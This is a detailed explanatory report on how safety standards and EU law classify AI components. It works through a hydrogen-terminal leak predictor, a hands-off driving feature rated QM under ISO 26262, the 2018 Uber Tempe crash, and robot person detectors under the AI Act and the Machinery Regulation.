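The scheme comes from ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted. The report is non-binding guidance and presents the scheme as an example. It was written because mature functional safety standards did not address AI, and some explicitly forbade it.

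The usage level describes the AI's role. In the table below, the examples for levels A2 and C follow the technical report, and the others are invented.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at a hydrogen terminal |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system, where it can make the system's decisions automatically | A network that decides when to close the valves |
| A2 | Works inside the safety-related system but can't make its decisions automatically | A network that diagnoses faults in the shutdown's sensors |
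| B1 | Helps only during development, and the resulting function can make decisions automatically | A tool that writes code for the shutdown |
| B2 | Helps only during development, with no automated decision-making | A tool that sorts test reports for the engineers |
| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A program that changes how often the shutdown has to act |
| D | Is not part of the safety function and has no impact on it, thanks to sufficient segregation and control of its behaviour | A program on a separate computer that forecasts hydrogen prices |

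A note on level A2 says that the evaluation can change with how much safety depends on the diagnosis. Another note says that level C includes AI that clearly provides extra risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. For level D, the technical report's example of segregation is a software "sandbox" that prevents the AI from affecting the safety function.

The technology class describes how well engineers can assure the AI:

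- Class I covers technology that engineers can develop and review using existing functional safety standards.
- Class II covers technology for which those standards are not enough, but for which engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that reduce the risk sufficiently.
- Class III covers technology for which no known methods are sufficient.

One component can contain elements from different classes. In a neural network, the C++ routines that do the arithmetic can be class I, while the trained model that runs on them is more likely to be class II or III.

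The technical report combines the two grades in a table. Levels A1 to C have the same entries, so they share a row here:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2, C | Existing standards' risk-reduction concepts apply | Those concepts apply, with additional requirements suited to the usage level | No suitable set of properties and methods known in 2024 | Offline only |
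| D | Existing concepts apply | Existing concepts apply | Existing concepts apply | Offline or online |

Level D allows a team to use AI that nobody knows how to assure and to let it keep learning in service, both of which level C prohibits. A developer with a class III model therefore has a strong incentive to conclude that the model has no impact on the safety function.

### Grading the predictor

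The team first has to write down the safety function, which at the terminal is to close the valves and stop the pumps when a sensor detects hydrogen at the flammability limit. Conventional logic performs this function, and the forecast can't trigger it, so the predictor is not at level A1. The predictor runs while the ship is taking on fuel, so it is not at either of the two development levels, B1 and B2.

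Level A2 is harder to exclude. Flehmig and colleagues call the predictor "part of the safety-related system" but not part of the safety function. Read literally, that puts it at level A2, which covers AI that is inside a safety-related system but makes no automatic decisions. But their diagram shows the predictor separately from the shutdown, so by "safety-related system" they probably mean the terminal's safety arrangements as a whole. If the team draws the system's boundary around the shutdown alone, the predictor is outside it.

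The predictor's role in ventilation is still difficult to grade. The technical report's definition of a safety function includes "other risk reduction measures" as well as electronic ones, and explicitly allows for non-technical functions. An operator who runs the fans on the predictor's advice to keep hydrogen below 4% is therefore arguably performing a safety function too. If the terminal's risk assessment relies on that operator to bring the risk down to an acceptable level, the predictor should be graded in the A range. If the operator provides extra risk reduction that the assessment doesn't rely on, the choice is between C and D.

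The researchers assign usage level D for several reasons. The shutdown has conventional logic and meets its required integrity level by itself. The predictor works from copies of the sensor readings and only recommends measures, which a person has to start. If the forecast is wrong and the hydrogen reaches the limit at a sensor, the shutdown still acts. The researchers describe the level as their interpretation of the technical report, and the design as a starting point that risk assessment should refine. They don't assign a technology class, but the class makes no difference at level D.

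These grounds are good evidence that a software fault in the predictor won't stop the shutdown from working, provided nothing can pass back along the connection that copies the sensor readings. But they mostly concern electronics and software, and the predictor was built to influence the operators, who are also connected to the shutdown.

### If operators believe a wrong forecast

The technical report's example for level C is AI that "increases or decreases the demand rate placed on a safety system". The predictor fits this example because it is supposed to help operators avoid shutdowns, which would reduce the demand rate, but would increase the rate if its predictions gave them false reassurance.

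An example with invented numbers illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose one leak a year would reach the flammability limit if nobody intervened, and the shutdown fails on 1 demand in 100.

| Situation | Share of leaks operators stop | Demands on the shutdown per year | Average time between shutdown failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No predictor | 50% | 0.5 | 200 years |
| Accurate forecasts | 80% | 0.2 | 500 years |
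| Falsely reassuring forecasts | 10% | 0.9 | 111 years |
| Operators never intervene | 0% | 1.0 | 100 years |

The bottom row supports the best defence of the researchers' position. If the engineers designed the shutdown on the assumption that operators never help, they have already accepted one failure in 100 years, and false reassurance from the predictor cannot raise the demand rate above the one they planned for. But if they counted on operators to stop half the leaks, they planned for one failure in 200 years, and a misleading predictor would make failures more frequent than that without any change to the shutdown. The study describes no such calculation, so a team copying the design would have to do its own.

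The definitions favour level C even when the engineers planned for no help from the predictor. The note on level C describes an AI function that reduces risk further and whose failure the plant can tolerate. The plan limits the harm that a bad forecast can do through the demand rate, but this does not mean the forecast has no impact.

The manual trigger creates a more direct problem. The automatic shutdown can act only on gas that reaches a sensor, but an operator can also act on other evidence, such as a damaged coupling on the video feed. Suppose she sees one, looks at the map, finds 2% hydrogen predicted everywhere, and waits. The Gaussian process makes predictions between the sensors, so the map may reassure her about places that the automatic shutdown can't check. The forecast has then delayed the shutdown without any electronic connection to it, so segregating the software doesn't prevent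 the delay.

Flehmig and colleagues want operators to help develop the system or be trained to read its ranges, and they advise acting conservatively when a range is wide. They argue that this adds no risk, because the worst result is an unnecessary safety measure. That is true of false alarms, but if the networks underestimate a large leak, operators may not take a measure that is needed. The range may not be wide enough to warn them, because it leaves out the error in the leak rate. The researchers reply that the shutdown contains this risk and that the predictor must therefore remain advisory. An advisory predictor can't open or close valves, but people can still act on its advice.

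Level C is therefore the better grade for this design. Regrading would take a moderate amount of work. The team would have to assign a technology class, probably class II if extra testing and a working monitor can make up for what existing standards lack, and class III if they can't. Class II would probably require some work that the researchers already recommend, such as collecting more data on leaks between 0.8 and 1.3 grams a second. Trials with operators, including some in which the forecast is wrong, would be a sensible addition.

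Level C would also rule out online learning. The researchers left it out of their design, though they note that level D permits it and that it could help in complex environments. It could do harm here because the model has no input for ventilation, and the researchers say that adding such measures would require an extension. If the model learned from leaks that operators had ventilated early, it would be trained on large leaks that stayed below 4%, without any data showing that the fans were the reason. Its next forecast for a large leak would be lower, and operators would have less reason to turn the fans on.

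A team can't use level D to justify skipping AI-specific analysis, because it needs some of that analysis to show that there is no impact. It has to know which leaks are missing from the training data before it can ask what an operator would do with a bad forecast. System-theoretic process analysis, which the researchers mention as a suitable method, would lead the team directly to that question, because an operator's failure to start the fans counts as a missing control action. For a price forecaster on a separate computer, this analysis would take only a few minutes.

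### From "is it AI?" to "which class?"

IEC 61508, the general standard behind most of this work, is still in its second edition, from 2010. The draft third edition adopts the technology classes under a new name, "software technology class". BSI, Britain's national standards body, gives the draft's scope on a web page inviting comments, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. The draft applies to software algorithms of class I, and to those of class II in combination with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. Its scope doesn't include class III.

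TS 22440 is a planned technical specification, written jointly by the international committees for AI and for functional safety. It is to have one part each for requirements, guidance and examples. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, the requirements cover AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI used to develop safety functions. Engineers are to use it alongside the functional safety standard for their own field. (Carmakers have a separate document on AI, ISO/PAS 8800.)

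Under the draft standard, a team doesn't have to decide, as it did under the Navy's test, whether fitting a straight line to 40 sensor readings makes a calibration an AI function. Engineers can specify, review and test the line with existing methods, so it belongs in class I whether or not it counts as AI. The couriers' 300 hand-written rules probably belong there too, even if expert systems count as AI. The image recogniser doesn't belong in class I, and its supplier can't change that by describing it as "advanced statistics".

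The committees had a practical reason to avoid the argument. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025) found it "very interesting" that they were standardizing safety and AI "while there still is debate about what AI really is". Kindermann, who heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, wrote this shortly before a meeting on TS 22440.

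Someone still has to choose the class, and that choice can be as contentious as the old one. The technical report puts technology in class I if existing standards are enough to develop and review it, so a team must judge whether the standard is sufficient before it knows whether it may use the standard alone. Two competent engineers could disagree about the hydrogen predictor's Gaussian process. One might propose class I because its 12 terms have only 45 adjustable numbers, which anyone can print on a page and inspect. The other might reply that its predictions also depend on 6,000 reference points, each with five coordinates that are adjusted in training, and that reviewing those 30,000 coordinates would not reveal what happens in a large leak. The second engineer has the better case, but readers of a summary would probably find the figure of 45 persuasive.

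The line between classes II and III depends on which methods engineers know, so it moves over time. A model in class III this year may move to class II after somebody develops a convincing way to test it. A safety file should therefore record the date of the classification and the reasons for it, so that a later reviewer can tell whether those reasons still hold.

The draft's scope neither forbids class III software nor specifies how to handle it. A note adds that safety integrity levels can apply to hardware running software of any class, including class III. This makes sense because the hardware can fail in the usual ways. But a supplier could truthfully advertise a processor running a class III network as suitable for a high integrity level, and a hurried buyer might assume that the rating covers the network's decisions.

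Knowing the class also doesn't tell a team whether the AI can affect a hazard. IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that carry out safety functions. If the terminal's owner declares the predictor to be outside the safety function, nobody has to assign it a class under the draft, and nobody rechecks its usage level. The scope also leaves out some systems that need less than the lowest integrity level. Kindermann reports that some people want only light regulation of these systems, but is uneasy about developers who "put some data into a system and cheer if it showed nice behaviour". Kindermann would still ask how these developers manage requirements and prove that the concept is valid.

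The third edition also limits its requirements on human factors to the hazard and risk analysis (IEC, 2026), which could help with the hydrogen case. That scope is narrow, but the analysis is the right place to ask what an operator will do with a reassuring map. The part on software has new requirements for development tools, which matter when AI writes code.

### Where the two documents stand

Neither the third edition of IEC 61508 nor TS 22440 was available in final form in early December 2026. Voting on the final drafts of the general and software parts of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, and the IEC catalogue still listed the general part as in development. The catalogue entry already used the name "IEC 61508-1:2026", which could easily mislead someone checking whether the standard is out. A listing for the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic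 safety-related systems* (2025), the draft part that defines the technology classes, shows a forecast publication date of 7 September 2026 next to the status "Not Published".

The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third edition. That is plausible after a November vote, although the page is out of date on earlier stages and still lists the 2025 voting draft as due in early 2026. The scope quoted on BSI's page comes from that draft, so teams should check the published wording before relying on it.

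TS 22440 is further behind. The comment period on the committee draft of its examples closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. In May, Belliardi (2026), secretary of the IEC committee responsible for industrial automation, listed all three parts as in progress in *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*. In October, the hydrogen study still referred to a committee draft. If the third edition comes out first, it will refer engineers with class II software to requirements that have not yet been published.

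## Driver assistance: AI components rated as not safety-related

The researchers who assigned the hydrogen predictor to usage level D knew that it was AI, but a car component can be dropped from the safety analysis before anybody asks what technology it uses. Carmakers rate hazards under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Its lowest rating, "quality management" (QM), adds no safety requirements. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), four engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, argue that teams wrongly treat QM components as free of hazards, and that AI makes this mistake more dangerous.

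### How a hazard gets its rating

Engineers first imagine a malfunction, such as brakes that come on by themselves, and a situation in which it would be dangerous. They then rate the resulting event on three scales:

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | – | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
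| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | – | High probability | – |

Exposure measures how likely the car is to be in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, not how likely the malfunction is.

The three classes together give each event a rating of either QM or an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the most demanding. The standard lists the ratings in a table of 36 combinations, which leaves out class 0, but each rating depends only on the sum of the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and 6 or less gives QM. Half of the combinations are QM.

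Abbaspour and colleagues give unintended airbag deployment as an example of ASIL D, brake-light failures as ASIL B, and the failure of both rear lights as ASIL A. A fault that suddenly turned the radio up to full volume might be rated S1 for severity, E4 for exposure and C1 for controllability. These add up to 6, which would make it a QM (quality management) event, and the carmaker's normal quality processes would be enough.

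### How a QM component drops out

Engineers rate events, and components inherit the rating. For an ASIL D event, they write a safety goal, turn it into requirements, and allocate those to sensors and programs. A QM event produces no such requirements, so the components involved in it are also labeled QM. A safety engineer planning the next phase will probably start from the list of components that have requirements, which leaves out the QM components.

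The car industry's guidance on AI doesn't bring components rated as not safety-related back into scope. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) leaves hazard analysis to other standards, mainly ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, the standard on performance insufficiencies. ISO/PAS 8800 is relevant to AI for which safety requirements "can foreseeably be allocated". If a team takes a QM rating as a reason to skip ISO 21448 as well, the component gets no safety requirements from either standard, so the guidance on AI isn't applied to it.

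The normal order is visible in Hawkins (2025), *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, which follows a learned road-sign detector. Analysis of the whole vehicle first determines how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Engineers then turn that into a requirement for the detector, which must find a stop sign in 95% of the video frames taken within 80 metres of one. Work on the training data comes after that. If the vehicle analysis had rated missed stop signs as QM, there would have been no figure to start from. (Even the 95% needs care. As worded, a detector could meet it by seeing 19 signs in every frame and never seeing the twentieth.)

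Nobody in this process has to claim that a component contains no AI, so a reviewer has no such claim to challenge. The safety file records a low rating, which may be correct. The Qualcomm engineers attribute the misunderstanding to "some individuals" but don't say how common it is or name a carmaker where it has occurred.

### A hands-off feature on the wrong road

The use case is a feature that steers the car while the driver's hands are off the wheel. It is Level 2 on the industry's 0-to-5 automation scale, so the driver must supervise it constantly. Its makers designed it for a limited set of conditions, called the operational design domain, such as divided highways with clear lane markings and moderate speeds.

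The AI component is the car's low-level perception, which processes raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), often using convolutional neural networks. It also determines whether the car is inside the operational design domain. If so, the car offers the driver the feature.

Suppose the car is on a road that looks like a motorway and runs close to a real one. The perception software wrongly identifies the road as the motorway, automated steering becomes available, and the driver accepts it. The car then computes a wrong trajectory, leaves its lane and hits another vehicle.

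The team rated this event under ISO 26262 as S2, E2 and C2, which add up to 6, so it is QM. The worksheet's safety goal entry begins, "Not safety relevant since driver is responsible".

The team then analysed the same feature under ISO 21448. That standard also covers foreseeable misuse by drivers, and since 2022 it has applied to all levels of driving automation, so it covers this feature. The team again rated severity S2 and controllability C2, but this screening doesn't use exposure. If both classes are above zero, the team must estimate the remaining risk and compare it with an acceptance criterion. The paper's text uses "or" in places, but the "and" in its worksheet makes more sense, since an event that can't injure anyone needs no estimate. The criterion could be that the feature is no riskier than a competent human driver. The paper's example of a numerical target is at most one undesired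 event per million kilometres.

A cause tree, which works backwards from the collision, traced the hazard to a possible learning problem in the perception software. The main remedy is to confirm the car's location using several different kinds of sensor. From this, the team derived nine requirements for the AI component, including these:

- It must combine at least GPS, camera and radar.
- It must lose less than 1% of its accuracy when GPS is off by 5 metres, the camera image is noisy or the weather is moderately bad.
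- It must be right at least 99% of the time about whether the car is inside the domain, with no more than one false classification in ten hours.
- Its accuracy must not differ by more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas, or between wet and dry roads.
- It must calculate its confidence at least five times a second. If the score falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and start slowing down within a tenth of a second.
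- If its estimate of the car's position drifts by more than 3 metres in 30 seconds, the car must alert the driver and slow to 10 km/h or less.

The second and fourth of these would lead a team to check its training data for missing places and weather. A hand-written program that located the car from GPS and a map would also need much of the rest, because it could confuse two parallel roads.

The numbers in the requirements need more work. At five classifications a second, ten hours of driving produce 180,000 classifications. The required accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 errors in that time, but the same requirement allows only one. Even one error in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres at motorway speed, a thousand times the example target, so the driver and the other safeguards would have to stop 999 out of 1,000 errors from becoming undesired events. A car that slows to 10 km/h on a motorway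 could also easily cause a rear-end collision. The team calls the requirements a proof of concept and describes how testing would tighten them.

### Was the first rating wrong?

The paper presents an argument with a worked example, although its conclusion mentions "real-world case studies". The team reports no tests of a trained model or a car, and did not measure the remaining risk but assumed for the sake of discussion that it exceeded the acceptance criterion. The example shows that two standards can treat the same event differently, but not how often a QM component has hurt somebody.

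A sceptic could reply that ISO 26262 would have caught the hazard if the team had rated it properly. The total of 6 is one short of ASIL A, so raising any of the three classes by one would have given it that rating. The paper says that hands-off features weaken the driver's role as a safeguard because drivers may not know the conditions in which the feature is safe, which sounds more like C3 than C2. The statement that the driver is responsible assigns blame but doesn't show whether a driver with both hands off the wheel can react in time.

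The reply is convincing for this example, which would have been stronger with an undisputed QM rating. But a better rating wouldn't solve the general problem. An event with S1 and C1 is correctly QM at every level of exposure, and ISO 21448 still requires an estimate of its risk. Also, an ASIL A rating would mainly require measures against hardware and software faults, but the perception software can put the car on the wrong road without any fault.

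The exposure scale is also a problem, for a reason that the paper doesn't discuss. It is designed for faults that are unrelated to the driving situation, so it can make a fault that the situation causes look much rarer than it is. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a car spends 1% of its driving time on roads beside motorways. If a random electronic fault switches the feature on once in a million hours, it will do so on one of those roads only once in 100 million hours, so the low exposure is a good reason to worry less about that fault. But suppose the perception software mistakes such a road for the motorway once in every 100 hours spent on one. Low exposure still limits this to one mistake per 10,000 hours of driving, but every mistake happens in the dangerous place, because the road itself causes it.

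### The Tempe crash

A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how perception software can fail without a fault while its developer relies on a person to step in. On the night of 18 March, a Volvo SUV with an experimental automated driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had built the system and was testing it with one operator in the driver's seat. The main account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. The report's findings do not involve a QM rating. Uber's group had no formal safety plan at the time.

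The car's own data give this timeline:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
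| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the car can no longer steer around it and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |
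| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | The operator takes the wheel |

The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. It normally predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and from a "goal" based on its classification, such as following the lane for a vehicle. But the system discarded the earlier positions whenever the classification changed, so it kept losing the evidence that the woman was moving as she walked steadily across the road. The car reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

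The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding her would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. In such cases, it delayed braking for one second to check for a false alarm or let the operator take over. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second. The system would then brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

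Most of the lost time came before the one-second suppression of braking. By a rough calculation from the NTSB figures, braking immediately at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared, instead of waiting out that second, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to just under 20. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so full braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach. Under both limits, the car would still have hit the woman at about 30 mph. An attentive driver who braked fully by 2 seconds before impact could have stopped in time. By then, the system had been tracking her for 3.6 seconds and still didn't predict that she would enter the car's path.

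### Which failures an AI-specific question would have exposed

The classifier's trouble with a person pushing a bicycle is the kind of problem that AI-specific analysis is meant to find. An analyst would have asked how many such people the training data contained, and how many of them were crossing at night away from a crosswalk. The timeline doesn't show whether such examples were missing, because it records only the system's outputs. An analyst could also have asked how often the classification of a single object changed as the car approached it. Ordinary accuracy scores don't measure this, because they count each picture separately.

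Most of the other weaknesses were ordinary design decisions. Uber's engineers chose to discard an object's earlier positions, to delay emergency braking, and not to brake hard when doing so would only soften an impact. According to the NTSB, "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Uber knew that people crossed away from crosswalks, because its operators routinely encountered them and trained for them on a closed course with motorised dummies. A traditional hazard analysis should have identified all of these weaknesses. For example, combining "braking" with "late" in a HAZOP leads directly to the one-second delay.

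Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, and the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling at about the Volvo system's top speed for detecting pedestrians, 43 mph. But in a British closed-course test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the Volvo also either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

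The rule about earlier positions raises both kinds of question. A learned classifier can change an object's label several times in a second, and an engineer who knows this would want to know what the rest of the software does each time. Someone who expects the label to stay the same, as it would with a barcode reader, has little reason to worry about a rule that deletes data when the label changes. Finding out what the software does takes one question and no access to the training data, but somebody has to know that the classifier is there.

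After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's earlier positions, consider that a pedestrian might jaywalk, and brake without the delay. In Uber's simulation, a later version of the software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash. Several things had changed at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better classification.

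The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor supervision of operators, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. A few months earlier, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. It had cameras that could show whether operators were paying attention, but it rarely checked the recordings. A hazard analysis that rates an event as controllable because a person is supervising also assumes that the person is paying attention, but the investigators described long periods of distraction as a typical effect of trusting automation too much.

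### What ISO/PAS 8800 covers

ISO published its document on AI in road vehicles in December 2024. Its scope, as reproduced by BSI, covers safety-related systems that use AI in series-production vehicles other than mopeds. An experimental system like Uber's, added to a production car for testing, is arguably outside that scope. The document addresses harmful behaviour caused by insufficient AI outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors, and focuses on machine learning. It gives no specific guidance on software tools that use AI, such as one that writes code for a brake controller.

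The newer document also covers some functions that ISO 21448 doesn't. ISO 21448 is for functions that depend on awareness of the car's surroundings, and ISO gives the example of an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance, which doesn't need that awareness. For all these systems, the newer document mostly sets out how to build a safety argument for a particular project, because AI is changing too quickly for detailed requirements that would suit every use.

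Carmakers need to consider AI outside the vehicle if it can affect the vehicle's safety, so they could miss relevant AI if they check only the components they install. The effect can be direct, as when a roadside camera detects a cyclist approaching from behind a building and alerts the car. It can also be indirect, as when an external system monitors cars in use and fails to detect a pattern of near misses. The document covers the car's interactions with these external elements but not their development, although their developers can use it as a reference if their own field has no guidance.

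The document is still in force, but ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026. An earlier plan to split it into two documents of the same type has ended, and ISO recorded the second as abandoned in March. ISO now plans to replace it with a series of full international standards and registered the first two projects on 7 October 2026. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will contain general requirements for any AI technology, and later parts can add detail for specific methods such as machine learning. Work on a separate technical report with automotive use cases began in June, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

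Registration is an early stage, so carmakers will have to use the 2024 document for some time. The registered scopes of both new parts also begin with "safety-related systems". Unless the final text changes this, a team that stops at a QM rating could still leave out an AI component under the new series.

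## An industrial robot that detects people: what European law counts as AI

Carmakers can leave a component out of their safety analysis without deciding whether it is AI, but a company that sells machines in the European Union has to decide, because its duties under two laws depend on the answer. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems in general. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets health and safety requirements for machines and treats some uses of machine learning as higher-risk. The two laws describe the technology differently, and lawmakers amended both in July 2026.

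### Three detectors for one robot

Suppose a robot arm stacks crates inside a fence with one opening. It takes 1 second to stop, and it must stop before anyone can reach it. The builder is considering three ways of detecting a person.

A light curtain sends a row of infrared beams across the opening. The robot stops if the light received from any beam falls below a brightness level that an engineer has chosen.

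A reflection sensor on the robot's base sends out infrared light and measures how much comes back. The strength of the reflection falls with the square of the distance d, so strength = k/d². To find k, the builder takes 60 readings of a colleague standing at known distances and fits the formula to them by simple regression, which gives k = 400. The robot should stop when a person is 2 metres away, so the program compares every later reading with a threshold of 400/2², or 100 units.

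The third detector is a neural network that labels camera images "person" or "clear". The builder trains it on labelled images and freezes it before sale.

### What makes something an AI system

The AI Act defines an AI system in one long sentence. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide it into seven elements:

1. The system is machine-based.
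2. It operates with some degree of autonomy.
3. It may adapt after deployment.
4. It has explicit or implicit objectives.
5. It infers from its input how to generate outputs.
6. The outputs are predictions, content, recommendations, decisions or the like.
7. The outputs can influence a physical or virtual environment.

Most of these elements don't distinguish between the three detectors. All are machine-based, have the objective of detecting people, and produce a decision to stop a heavy arm without manual control. Under the definition, a system "may" adapt after deployment but doesn't have to, so freezing the network doesn't take it outside the law.

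The remaining part of the definition is inference, which the European Commission interprets as referring mainly to how developers build the system. It counts two families of technique: machine learning, and logic- and knowledge-based methods, which draw conclusions from facts and rules that experts have encoded. The preamble to the AI Act excludes systems that only execute rules written by people, such as the light curtain. The neural network counts as AI, and the Commission's guidelines give image classifiers as an example.

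The fitted threshold is harder to classify. The guidelines describe supervised learning as learning from inputs paired with correct outputs, and the builder did pair 60 readings with 60 distances. But they also leave out four kinds of simple system:

- Systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or speed up or approximate established methods, such as a learned model that replaces part of a weather simulation.
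- Basic data processing, which follows fixed human rules with no learning at any stage, such as a database filter.
- Classical heuristics, such as a chess program that uses minimax search and hand-written scoring.
- Simple prediction systems, whose performance a basic statistical rule can match, such as a forecast that tomorrow will be as warm as last week's average.

The threshold is probably not an AI system, because it roughly fits the exclusion for simple prediction in the Commission's guidelines. One number fitted to data is about as basic as statistical learning gets, although the guidelines' examples are mostly averages used as forecasts or benchmarks, and none involves stopping a robot. The other exclusions fit less well. The one for basic data processing doesn't apply because the threshold's value came from data, and the one that mentions linear and logistic regression is for optimisation,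 which the sensor doesn't do. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission itself warns against applying the definition mechanically, so a firmer answer would have to come from the EU's Court of Justice.

Some of the exclusions could also cover things that most engineers would call AI. The exclusion for simple prediction depends on performance, so read literally it would exclude a neural network that does no better than the one-number formula, even though two detectors with the same average performance can miss different people. The exclusion for optimisation covers machine learning that speeds up physical simulations. A supplier could argue that it covers the hydrogen predictor, which replaces a slow gas simulation. The argument is weak, because the Commission's example feeds learned estimates into an established physics model, and the predictor does not use one. But if the argument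 succeeded, a system containing seven neural networks would not legally count as AI.

The guidelines are no clearer about whether systems built on hand-written knowledge count as AI. They list expert systems and search methods among AI techniques, but then exclude minimax search and refer to certain "non-AI" expert systems in medicine. The delivery robots' 300 rules from couriers could be classified either way.

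### What makes it a safety component

The AI Act places its main safety requirements on "high-risk" systems. To be high-risk, an AI system in a product must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, or be such a product itself. Those laws must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside organisation checks the product before sale.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified the term "safety component" in July 2026. A component can qualify either because its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or because its failure or malfunction endangers them. Systems used solely for convenience, performance optimisation or similar non-safety purposes don't qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

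The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give almost the same robot cell as an example. An AI vision system detects a person and triggers a safe stop or slows the robot to prevent injury. That purpose makes the vision system a safety component. The draft quotes the definition of "safety component" as it stood before July, but lawmakers then wrote the same interpretation of "safety function" into the AI Act.

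A supplier has a lot of control over the stated purpose, because it writes the instructions, technical documents and sales materials. It could sell the same network as a "cycle-time optimiser" that runs the arm at full speed when the cell is empty and slows it when someone comes in. The stated purpose would then be productivity, but the network would still be a safety component, because if it missed a person, the arm would run at full speed beside them. The draft has a similar example, a program that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. That program is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. A program that only schedules the heating isn't, because its failure would only leave the house cold or raise the bill.

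Lane assistance is another example in the draft. A carmaker may offer it to make driving more pleasant, but it can steer the car into a collision. The worksheet for the hands-off driving feature, by contrast, listed the hazard as "not safety relevant" because the driver was responsible.

In its draft, the European Commission includes missed detections, drift and late outputs in "failure or malfunctioning". A network that overlooks a kneeling worker can therefore count as malfunctioning in law, even though an engineer would call this a performance insufficiency. The danger must be more than theoretical. The draft lists the system's architecture and its failure modes and effects as the key evidence. A company therefore can't use the legal answer to decide whether to do a hazard analysis, because it needs some hazard analysis to reach that answer.

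### Does a frozen model "evolve"?

The Machinery Regulation's list of higher-risk products doesn't use the AI Act's definition of AI. According to a European Parliament summary, six categories of machinery need a third-party assessment. One covers safety components that perform safety functions through "machine learning approaches" and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Another covers machines with such systems built in.

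These categories are in Part A of the regulation's first annex. Part B lists other products, for which the rules are looser. The *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), from the EU's Machinery Expert Group, explain the difference. For Part A, a notified body, meaning an officially designated assessment organisation, must always be involved. For Part B, manufacturers can declare compliance themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. (A harmonised standard is one that the EU accepts as a way of showing compliance with a law.)

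It is disputed whether the camera network, which stops learning before sale, has "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that it does, because the model evolved during training, the results appear during operation, and regulators were worried about unpredictability, which freezing the model doesn't remove. On this reading, most machine-learning components that perform safety functions need assessment by a notified body. Intertek sells such services, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

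The wording gives some support to a narrower reading. In ordinary English, something self-evolving changes by itself, which a frozen network doesn't do. If every trained model counted, "self-evolving" would add nothing to "machine learning approaches".

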